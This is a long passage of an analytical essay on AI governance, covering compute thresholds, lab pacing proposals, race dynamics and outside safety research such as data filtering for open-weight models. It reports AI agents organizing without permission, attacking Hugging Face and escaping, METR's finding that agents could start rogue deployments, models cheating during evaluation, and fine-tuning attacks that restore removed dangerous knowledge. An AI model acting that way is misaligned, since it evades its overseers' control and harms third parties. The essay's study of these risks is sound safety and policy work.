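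Many developers fall outside these laws. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI trained Grok 4 with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above every threshold in the table. GPT-5, at 6.6 × 10^25, is above the European threshold but below California's, although SB 53 still covers OpenAI if any of its other models crossed 10^26. Kimi K2.5, at 5.8 × 10^24, is below both. The European Commission can still add a model below 10^25 if it judges the model dangerous enough.

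The laws apply even less to people who modify somebody else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, they normally become responsible for it as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used for the original. The researchers who made s1-32B in 26 minutes used far less than that, and OpenClaw's creator didn't train a model. So the laws largely miss the route by which a team of modest skill is most likely to produce something dangerous. They could block that route indirectly by making the original developer more careful before it publishes the weights, but most of the strongest open-weight developers are in China, where American states have little power over them.

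California's line of 10^26 FLOP may miss some leading models too. On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less compute than that to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, also reports McCandlish's view that relying on that line alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) thinks that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

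Liability law has no threshold, so anyone whose carelessness harms others may have to pay for it, however small their project. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, arguing that obeying an AI safety law should not protect a company from being sued, and that states should remain free to go beyond any federal law. But the threat of a lawsuit works best on developers with money to lose. A team with $100,000 risks the same $100,000 whether it causes a million dollars of damage or a trillion, and no court will be able to collect anything after a large enough catastrophe.

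### How a fixed threshold ages

The figure of 10^26 FLOP first appeared in American policy in October 2023, in an executive order that President Biden signed and President Trump later revoked. Since then, developers have learned to do more with less. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, then a capability that once took C takes

C ÷ r^t

after t years. With r = 3, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^26 ÷ 81, or about 1.2 × 10^24, four years later. A law that still drew the line at 10^26 would then ignore a developer who matched the models it was written for with about an eightieth of the computation.

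The true rate is probably faster than threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts scores from many tests on a single scale, then separates improvement due to larger training runs from improvement due to better software. Epoch AI summarizes the result as a drop of around sixfold each year in the computation needed for the same capability.

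| Years since the law | Needed if r = 3 | Needed if r = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^22 |

At the price DeepSeek gave for training V3, 10^26 FLOP costs about $170 million. Even if chips got no cheaper, the same capability would cost about $2 million after four years if the compute it needs fell threefold a year, and about $130,000 if it fell sixfold a year. If lawmakers had lowered the 10^26 FLOP threshold sixfold a year from October 2023, it would have been about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP by January 2026, and Kimi K2.5 would have been well over it.

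A post on the forum LessWrong, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, proposes a much higher rate of progress for developers who are catching up. At sixtyfold a year, the law's 10^26 threshold would be out of date within months. A commenter objected that the result depends mainly on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of computation, so later models could easily match them with far less. The objection seems right as a criticism of the estimate, but regulators should still consider this effect, because a threshold based on one inefficient model may go out of date very quickly at first and more slowly afterwards.

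Even the sixfold rate becomes doubtful when extrapolated over four years. It comes from models near the frontier, and Gundlach and colleagues found that better algorithms helped small training runs much less than large ones. A capability may also become less dangerous as defenses improve. A model that could break into most hospitals in 2026 might break into few in 2030 if the hospitals have updated their software.

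Lawmakers can lower the compute threshold. Anthropic supported 10^26 operations as a starting point when California was considering SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. But at sixfold progress per year, a tenfold cut makes up for only about 1.3 years of progress (ln 10 ÷ ln 6). McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently than its competitors.

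David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, opposes the lower figure. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thinks a federal bill drafted by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley." He has a point, since 10^25 FLOP costs only about $17 million at DeepSeek's rate. As chips get cheaper, more ordinary companies will exceed any fixed compute threshold, while more dangerous capabilities will become possible below it.

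A revenue test like the one in SB 53 protects startups, but it could miss a developer that earns very little because it gives capable models away. Regulators could instead go by what a model can do, which McCandlish suggests considering alongside compute, but then they have to know which developers to test. The great advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer knows before training starts whether it will cross the line, and a regulator with access to data centers may be able to tell too.

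### Agreements among the leading labs

Altman and Brockman's proposal of November 30, 2026 would bind only the most capable developers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, identifies two principles in it. Limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a lab must show that it has enough safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where that limit should be, who would check that labs complied, or what would happen to labs that didn't.

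They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, the measure of text prediction that Pachocki had proposed a week earlier. Kaplan welcomed the proposal in Anthropic's reply on December 4, published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. Kaplan also gave three reasons why pretraining loss, the same measure in another form, makes a poor limit by itself. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) is a detailed Chinese account of the reply.

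A model's loss doesn't reflect the capability it gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Labs could also easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. And a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

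A common limit would also be hard to set in practice because each lab measures loss on its own data. As Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, this means readers can compare the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's loss curves but not their heights. Labs would first need to agree on a common test.

Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These seem closer to what people fear, but they are harder to measure. METR's attempt to assess the research speedup at Anthropic left the researchers very uncertain.

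In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators working inside each company, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and power to slow frontier development generally. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. The government could block a model's release, or even its internal use, if the risk were unacceptable.

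Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much time such measures would buy, using the AI Futures Project's model. The figures are medians of very wide ranges:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days, required by law | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
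| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying voluntarily | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

Anthropic also delayed a pretraining run by six weeks. Using his model, Lifland estimates that this puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continued during the delay. That estimate is probably slightly too low. Still, a pause that sounds long may achieve little if it covers only one part of the work.

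Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, instead propose limiting what companies use their chips for. Each company would log every job it runs, with its purpose and the hours of chip time, and auditors would check the log. In their example, the limit cuts research to make models more capable from 66 to 20 percent of a company's computing power, and serving customers then takes 51 percent. A company could keep all its chips and much of its income. Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could get around the simple version, but they think stricter auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent.

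All these schemes suit the leader-only view, because they depend on detailed knowledge of a few companies. Their effect on a follower would depend greatly on how it made progress. A company four months behind would start below any capability limit and could continue at full speed until it reached the limit. If it learned mainly by copying the leaders, it would soon run out of things to copy, but if it could make the discoveries itself, the limit would only give it time to catch up.

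### Rules that reach everyone

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted an agreement that would bind everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold, and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Further training of an existing model could use at most 10^23 FLOP. Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and accept inspections. Members would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI.

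Registering as few as 16 chips makes sense if the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling quickly. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent of that rate, 16 of them perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, far too few to train a modern frontier model. But if the compute needed falls sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would be within reach of that cluster in about three and a half years. If it falls threefold a year, that would take between five and six years.

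The same arithmetic explains the limits on research. If methods become six times as efficient each year, a capability that now needs 10^26 FLOP would fit under a cap of 10^24 in ln 100 ÷ ln 6, or about 2.6 years, so a cap on computation alone would delay it only that long. To prolong the delay, governments would have to stop people from finding more efficient methods or keep lowering the cap, which would eventually cover ordinary software.

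The harm to research and liberty is greatest here. A better training method might fit on a single page, and the person who finds it may only want to make medical software cheaper. A government that wanted to suppress it would have to watch what researchers read, write and say to one another. Even so, the agreement might not stop a weak developer from modifying a strong model that is already public. Training s1-32B, a model made this way, took far less than 10^23 FLOP and only 16 chips, too few to count as a cluster that must be registered. The agreement would help mainly by preventing anyone from publishing stronger models for such developers to modify.

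Some less restrictive plans would let researchers publish new methods and rely on governments to monitor every cluster large enough to use them. backslashN worries that McCandlish's disclosure undermines these plans, because if leading models already take less than 10^26 FLOP, clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be enough to make something dangerous. That concern is reasonable, though a run of 10^26 FLOP still takes about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40 percent efficiency, and a cluster that size would be hard to hide.

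Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet. Meanwhile, the United States has acted alone to restrict chips. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese labs had been renting Nvidia chips abroad that they could not legally import.

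*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. Moonshot's latest model started about two months behind by Raschka's measure, which adds a day to the lag for every day without a better open-weight model. The lag would average about 5 months (2 + 3) with a release every six months and 8 months (2 + 6) with one a year, assuming that each new model also starts about two months behind and that no other open-weight developer releases a better one in between.

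Three extra months would help the people repairing software. But the rule slows down one of the world's most skilled followers and does nothing about a careless person with a gaming computer and a model that Moonshot has already published. It also gives Chinese companies a stronger reason to develop their own chips, which the United States would not control.

### Would careless rivals overtake a careful lab?

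Leading labs often say they can't slow down alone because less careful ones would overtake them. Anthropic has built this reasoning into its policy. From 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic said it would still delay if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

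The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a comparable clause. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly disclose the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause is narrower than Anthropic's argument because it depends on what a rival has released, not on what rivals might do, but it still lets a careless company lower the standard for a more careful one.

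Critics have condemned Anthropic's change. A statement organized by the Center for AI Safety in November 2026 called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cited the February decision. The Next Web, in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), lists Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark among the signatories, who range from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster.

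Amodei now says that the industry must slow down, but that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and he denies that its strategy means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI." He wants a leading company to set an example that others copy, but concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz objects that other companies copy the speed as well as the precautions, and that Anthropic could set nearly as good an example from second place.

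Whether a careful lab should hold back depends on two things about its rivals. Let a be the chance of a disaster if the lab hurries and c the smaller chance if it takes its time. Let q be the chance that a rival overtakes it while it does so, and f the chance of a disaster if that happens. Taking its time is the safer choice if

(1 − q) × c + q × f < a.

Suppose a is 20 percent, c is 10 percent and f is 40 percent. The lab should wait unless q, the chance of being overtaken, is more than one in three. If its rival is far behind, q is close to zero, and the lab should wait even if the rival is reckless. If f is only 15 percent, the lab should wait even if the rival is certain to overtake it, because the rival would still be safer than the lab in a hurry. In general, hurrying can be the safer choice only if rivals are close and more dangerous than a hurried leader.

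Few rivals are clearly both close to the leading lab and less careful than it. OpenAI and Anthropic are very close to each other, but neither has a convincing claim to be so much safer that it should hurry to beat the other. The best Chinese developers have published less evidence of care, but they are months behind. A team of modest skill may be reckless, but it is even further behind, so someone who believes only the most capable lab could create dangerous AGI can't use that team as a reason to hurry.

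The weak-developer view isn't a good reason to hurry either. If careless developers can reproduce a leader's work within months, hurrying wins only a brief head start and gives them something to copy sooner. Hurrying makes sense only if the head start is long enough to be useful but short enough that a pause would lose it.

OpenAI has provided a small test of whether a lab that pauses falls behind. It paused some frontier training in August 2026, partly because of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that its next model might reach the company's highest category of hacking risk. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic saw no need to pause. In September, after an agent escaped, OpenAI again stopped training and testing its most capable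 models, "at a real competitive cost" in its own words. In November, its GPT-6.2 Astra was still roughly tied with Anthropic's best public model.

The monitoring is a lasting but manageable expense. If a lab's computing power grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending has, the lab makes up a 20 percent overhead in about seven weeks (ln 1.2 ÷ ln 4 of a year). Most estimates put the followers further behind than that. But a rival at the same level could take the lead in that time, so the precaution is easier to take if all the leading labs take it.

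These pauses lasted weeks, and a much longer one would be different. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, and that America's lead over China is far too short for that. This is the best version of the argument against slowing down alone. Lifland would still have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible rather than race, partly to show China that the offer was serious, and try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to continue, and then as slowly as possible without losing the race.

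Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing isn't in a country's interest even if one accepts most of what its supporters believe. The supporters assume that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it could dominate the world, that it matters a great deal who does, and that somebody else is already racing or will be. They treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does:

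| | Rival doesn't race | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We don't race | 3 | 0 |
| We race | 4 | 2 |

The numbers are our country's payoffs, and only their order matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including an AI takeover, misuse of an obedient AGI and a preventive war, and that the winner would suffer from them too. If, for illustration, this extra danger takes 1.5 off each payoff for racing (the bottom row), leaving 2.5 and 0.5, then racing is better only if the rival also races. If the rival is as likely to race as not, racing and restraint are each worth 1.5 on average, so anything that makes the rival less likely to race, such as a credible agreement, makes restraint the better choice.

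Supporters of racing also argue that alignment researchers need advanced models to study, so slowing AI development would slow their work too. This argument was more persuasive when models were weak. Leading labs now reportedly have models that their own staff find hard to contain, and they could study those models during a long pause.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that countries can influence one another through cooperation or deterrence. Their argument concerns powerful states, which can negotiate. It applies less well to an anonymous team that would ignore any agreement, although such a team is also the least likely to win a race.

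A lab that sincerely fears careless rivals has good reason to support rules that would slow them too. Amodei does this to some extent. He asks for independent evaluators and waiting periods at the leading companies, and he also backs three bills on chips and chipmaking, which Mowshowitz names as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

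## What can safety researchers outside the leading labs usefully do?

Safety researchers at universities and nonprofits can invent methods, test models and publish the results, but they can't pause a training run or pass a law. An old objection holds that their research is pointless because somebody who skips safety will build AGI first. Rendall and colleagues restated this worry in 2026. They think building AGI is faster and easier without regard for its safety, so people willing to ignore safety may get there first.

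### The 2008 exchange

Shane Legg objected to Yudkowsky's plan in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, two years before co-founding DeepMind. He understood the plan as finding an extremely robust solution to Friendly AI, and only then building a powerful AGI. Legg thought that anyone who tried to solve safety without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected solving safety to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that waited for a safety solution was unlikely to build AGI first.

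Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, answered that building an AGI sooner gains nothing unless its builders know it will turn out well. Yudkowsky seemed to agree. He told Legg that developers can't add safety to a finished AGI. He saw Friendly AI research as AGI research that rules out a large share of possible designs because they are unstable.

Legg said that this didn't change his point. He thought Yudkowsky's group was unlikely to affect the future because it was one small team among many, attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. He would rather make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, even if that only reduced the chance of it killing everyone from almost certain to probable.

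The two sides disagreed about whether partial safety is worth anything. Nesov compared the problem to guessing a 150-bit key. Someone who has found 100 bits still faces 2^50 possibilities, about a quadrillion. Finding ten more leaves 2^40, about a trillion, which makes a correct guess a thousand times more likely but still extremely unlikely. If safety is like this, last-minute precautions achieve almost nothing. Legg's position makes more sense if risk falls gradually, because cutting it from 90 to 80 percent would then raise everyone's chance of survival from 10 to 20 percent.

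Experience with current models supports Legg's view. Monitors and safety training don't eliminate bad behavior, but they make it rarer, which is still an improvement. Nesov's comparison may apply to an AGI that actively searches for gaps in its developers' precautions, since one gap could be enough to defeat them.

A third reader pointed out that if Yudkowsky finished the safety work just as somebody else was finishing an AGI, they might be able to combine the two. This seems the best answer to the claim that outside safety work is pointless. Safety researchers can be useful without building AGI first, as long as they have a result before the developer who does build it does something irreversible, and that developer is willing and able to use the result.

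### Who has to use the result?

If only the leading labs can create dangerous AGI, outsiders should evaluate those labs' models, develop safety methods the labs will adopt, or work for them. The methods can be difficult and expensive to use, because the labs have experts and large budgets.

If a weakly competent developer could also create dangerous AGI, safety methods that only experts can use are not enough. Researchers would then need to publish inexpensive methods that developers can apply without much understanding, or make the models that weak developers download safer. They should also work on defenses that help no matter who built the dangerous system, such as fixing vulnerable software.

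To roughly compare two projects, researchers can multiply each type of developer's share of the danger by the chance that it uses the method and by how much the method lowers the risk, then add up the results. For example, a specialist method might lower the risk by 30 percentage points but be usable only by leading labs, which have a 50 percent chance of using it. A simple public method might lower the risk by only 10 points, but every developer has a 50 percent chance of using it. If leading labs account for 80 percent of the danger, the specialist method is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 30 = 12 points and the simple one 0.5 × 10 = 5. The simple method is better only if leading labs account for less than a third of the danger.

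So even someone who takes the risk from weak developers seriously may have good reason to work on methods for the leading labs. But the numbers are invented, and the chance that a lab will adopt an outsider's idea is particularly hard to guess.

### Methods that leading labs adopt

Safety frameworks are the clearest example of leading labs adopting an outside idea. In a framework, a company states which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. ARC Evals, the nonprofit now called METR, developed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic credited it with inspiring the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar documents by mid-2024, and California now requires large frontier developers to publish one.

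That is a lot of influence for a small nonprofit, but a company can still drop its promises, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. The idea may have spread so quickly partly because promises are easy to make while the dangerous capabilities are still hypothetical.

More technical methods usually have a drawback from the start. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, gives the example of an AI agent that explains its reasoning in a form people can read, which might make it safer but slower. The plan recommends measuring both effects on realistic tasks and then improving the design to reduce the slowdown. Outsiders can do some of this work, but without access to a lab's best models they may struggle to show that a method will still work on those models.

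Joining a lab solves the problem of access. Legg chose this route and contributed to the Google DeepMind plan. When Google bought his company, the forum post *Google may be trying to take over the world* asked whether anyone had politely talked to Google about not killing all humans by accident. An employee is well placed to raise that concern, but gives up some freedom to publish and may help the lab move faster.

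### Evaluating the leaders' models

Independent evaluators can get some of the access that a lab's employees have. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and gave it private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not yet make one very hard to shut down.

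This was a useful warning. METR's investigation found that OpenAI's agents had organized themselves without permission and attacked Hugging Face that July. But METR had no power to make any company act on its findings.

The companies also kept considerable control over the early 2026 exercise. They could not veto the final report, but any of them could withdraw silently before approving the release of its private information. They could also remove private details, and METR mentioned a removal only where it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced these choices.

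The most worrying of these terms is the one that let companies leave silently. If a fifth company had joined and then left because the findings looked bad, the public would never have heard. The four companies that stayed may therefore give too favorable a picture of the industry.

Evaluators also rely on what companies tell them. For GPT-5, OpenAI answered a list of questions from METR, called an assurance checklist. The answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR also used an AI to read GPT-5's reasoning. The review found many cases of cheating, but it helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. Outsiders could not have done all of this with only the public version.

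Outside evaluation hardly reaches careless developers, because they have to invite the evaluator. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations of models since 2023. METR carried out 12 of them in partnership with developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, without the companies' involvement. Anyone can test an open-weight model without permission, but usually only after its release, when nobody can recall it.

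Evaluators have few people for all this work. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes someone at METR who calls it and similar organizations "woefully under-resourced" and says they are struggling to build tests fast enough. Evaluators are also targets for attackers. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models. Attackers who broke into an evaluator with access to unreleased models could do far more damage.

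### Making open-weight models safer

Outside researchers could make it harder for a modestly skilled team to turn a strong open-weight model into something dangerous. This requires safeguards that survive modification. Most existing ones don't, because safety training tends to hide a model's dangerous knowledge rather than remove it, and a few hundred steps of further training can make it accessible again.

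In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, the UK's AISI and the University of Oxford tried to keep models from learning about biological threats in the first place. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Some models learned from the full collection of text and others from versions without documents related to the topic.

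Their filter worked in two stages. A program searched each document for suspicious terms, and any document with at least two went to a small AI model trained to recognize dangerous biology. More than 90 percent of documents passed the first stage and skipped the second. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation used in training. In the strictest version, the team dropped the second stage and removed every document the first stage flagged, about 8 percent of the main collection.

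O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model could score 46 percent on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, so they removed questions that models could answer by such tricks. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtering had no apparent effect on the models' unrelated abilities.

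The team then attacked the models by training them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the missing biology. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text also failed to restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, though it quickly undid the main rival method.

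This is an impressive result for a cheap method, but it wouldn't stop a determined attacker. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost about $70 at the rate DeepSeek assumed, $2 an hour for each chip. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be the greater obstacle, since the collection they used cost over $200,000 to make, including its tests. If someone published a similar collection of truly dangerous material, later attackers would avoid most of that expense.

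Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant scientific abstract. Adding a method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented this. No combination of defenses stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. But an attacker who already has the right documents may gain little from the model, because they could read the documents themselves.

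The models were small, and answers to multiple-choice questions are weak evidence of whether someone could make a weapon. Hacking knowledge would probably be harder to filter out than biology knowledge, because much of it also makes a model good at programming.

Later work has mostly supported the basic idea. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested it on models with 1.8 billion parameters, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Restoring that knowledge took 13 times as much training text when researchers had removed individual medical tokens from the original data as when they had tried to erase the knowledge afterwards. When they had removed whole documents instead, it took only 1.5 times as much. Larger models needed less retraining in proportion to their original training, so the protection may weaken as models grow.

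In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further than filtering by pushing a model away from medical text during its original training. In a 1-billion-parameter model, restoring the medical knowledge took over 20 times as much text as after filtering alone.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) challenges how people interpret these results. In an experiment on the models from *Deep Ignorance*, rewriting some of a model's internal numbers without changing its answers reversed which of two models learned the unwanted material more slowly under attack. The finding covers only particular runs with limited retraining, but it means that slow relearning doesn't by itself prove that the missing information is what protects a model.

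If weak developers could create dangerous AGI, filtering training data is useful because it requires nothing of them. The company that trains the original model does the filtering, and anyone who later modifies the model starts with one that lacks the filtered knowledge. Some leading developers had already said they filter their data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely how. O'Brien and colleagues published their own code, so developers behind the leaders, such as Moonshot and Zhipu AI, can copy the method if they choose to.

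Filtering training data addresses misuse much better than misalignment. Removing toxic text has not reliably produced models that resist toxic requests, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies. Filtering out documents that contain suspicious terms would not remove a model's tendency to avoid being shut down. *Deep Ignorance* is good evidence that outsiders can make open-weight models safer in some ways, but its method doesn't solve misalignment, the problem that most troubled Yudkowsky in 2008.

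### Why a careless developer may ignore a cheap method

Economists who study AI sometimes call the extra cost of a safe system a safety tax. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models how it can grow. If a developer spends X on safety and its system has performance p, its safety is

s = A × X^α ÷ p^θ,

where A measures how productive the spending is, α how quickly safety rises with spending, and θ how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. With α and θ both at 0.5, a system with four times the performance is only half as safe for the same spending. Restoring the original level of safety would take four times the money.

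A safety method can also slow a developer down. *To regulate or not* (2019) models an AI race in which careful developers pay a fee that careless ones avoid, and careless ones also move faster. If they move 1.5 times as fast, they finish in eight months what takes a careful developer twelve. Even if outside researchers cut the fee to zero, the careful developer would still finish four months later.

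A developer that would bear little of the harm from a disaster may be unwilling to pay even a small amount to make it less likely. A method that lowers the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent is worth $10 billion to the world. But a developer that can lose at most $10 million gains only $100,000 from the method, so it has no selfish reason to pay $200,000. If the developer also underestimates the risk a hundredfold, the method will seem worth only $1,000, less than the cost of having an engineer read about it for a week.

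*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes an easier method that takes a single sentence. Training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in general. If the developer adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during that training, the model rarely shows this general bad behavior once the instruction is removed. But a user can easily bring the behavior back by telling the model that it is evil, and even an instruction to write insecure code brings some of it back, so a developer who didn't know this might think the fault was gone.

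Safety methods that need few resources will reach careless developers most reliably if they are built into tools those developers already use. A developer who would never read a safety paper may still leave a safe default setting on.

### Developers can spend cheaper safety on speed

Developers who do adopt a safety method may use it to take more risk elsewhere. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that gives conditions under which safety breakthroughs don't lead to safer AI. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains this result through risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. Cyclists with helmets may ride a little faster, which usually offsets only part of the helmet's benefit, but competition between companies can lead them to take enough extra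 risk to offset all of a safety method's benefit.

Suppose each unit of performance adds one percentage point to the risk of disaster, so a lab at performance 10 runs a 10 percent risk. If a breakthrough halves the risk per unit, the lab can stay at performance 10 and run a 5 percent risk, or move to performance 20 and run a 10 percent risk again. A lab with close rivals will be tempted to choose the higher performance.

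The result depends on the lab being able to go faster. If further performance is impossible or too expensive, the lab is at what the model calls a performance boundary. Cheaper safety then always lowers the risk. With a boundary at 12 in the example, the risk would fall to 6 percent. A small improvement in safety may therefore achieve nothing, while a larger one helps because it takes companies to the boundary. Total risk can even rise in the model, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because the necessary assumptions are so restrictive.

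The model implies that better safety methods may do the most good among developers who care least about safety. These developers are already going as fast as they can, so better methods would not lead them to speed up. A more careful lab may be holding back an AI system until its monitors improve, so better monitors would let it proceed. But the model assumes that every developer knows how to use the new methods, and a weakly competent one may not.

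Researchers outside the leading labs still have reason to work on safety. Their work is more valuable when rules also limit capability, because a lab that has reached the legal limit can't build a more capable system just because it has become easier to make systems safe.

### Does outside safety work speed up AI?

Some safety methods also make AI more useful, which encourages companies to build more of it. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Legg and Amodei, developed it in 2017, partly to make AI follow human wishes. OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT, which did much to start the current race.

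Researchers inside the labs did that work, but an outsider could do the same. Nesov saw the danger in 2008. He accepted that safety researchers might learn about the problem by thinking about how to build AGI, but held that they should never do so in order to build it.

The objection that safety research can speed up AGI is much stronger for some kinds of work than for others. Removing a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses doesn't make it more capable, but a reliable way to make agents follow instructions would be worth billions to any company selling them. Such research may still be worthwhile. If it brings AGI forward by a month and lowers the risk of disaster by one percentage point, it does more good than harm unless an extra month of preparation would have lowered the risk by more than that.

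Whether to publish a safety method depends partly on who could build a dangerous system. If only the leading labs could, a researcher might share a sensitive method with them privately, much as Emery-Xu and colleagues advise sharing safety knowledge with the leader. If weaker developers could too, secrecy would keep the method from people who badly need it, but publishing it might also help them build more capable systems. Researchers can sometimes publish their work while withholding the material that would be most useful for building a dangerous system. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but not the text they had filtered out, which would have been convenient for anyone wanting to train a more dangerous model.

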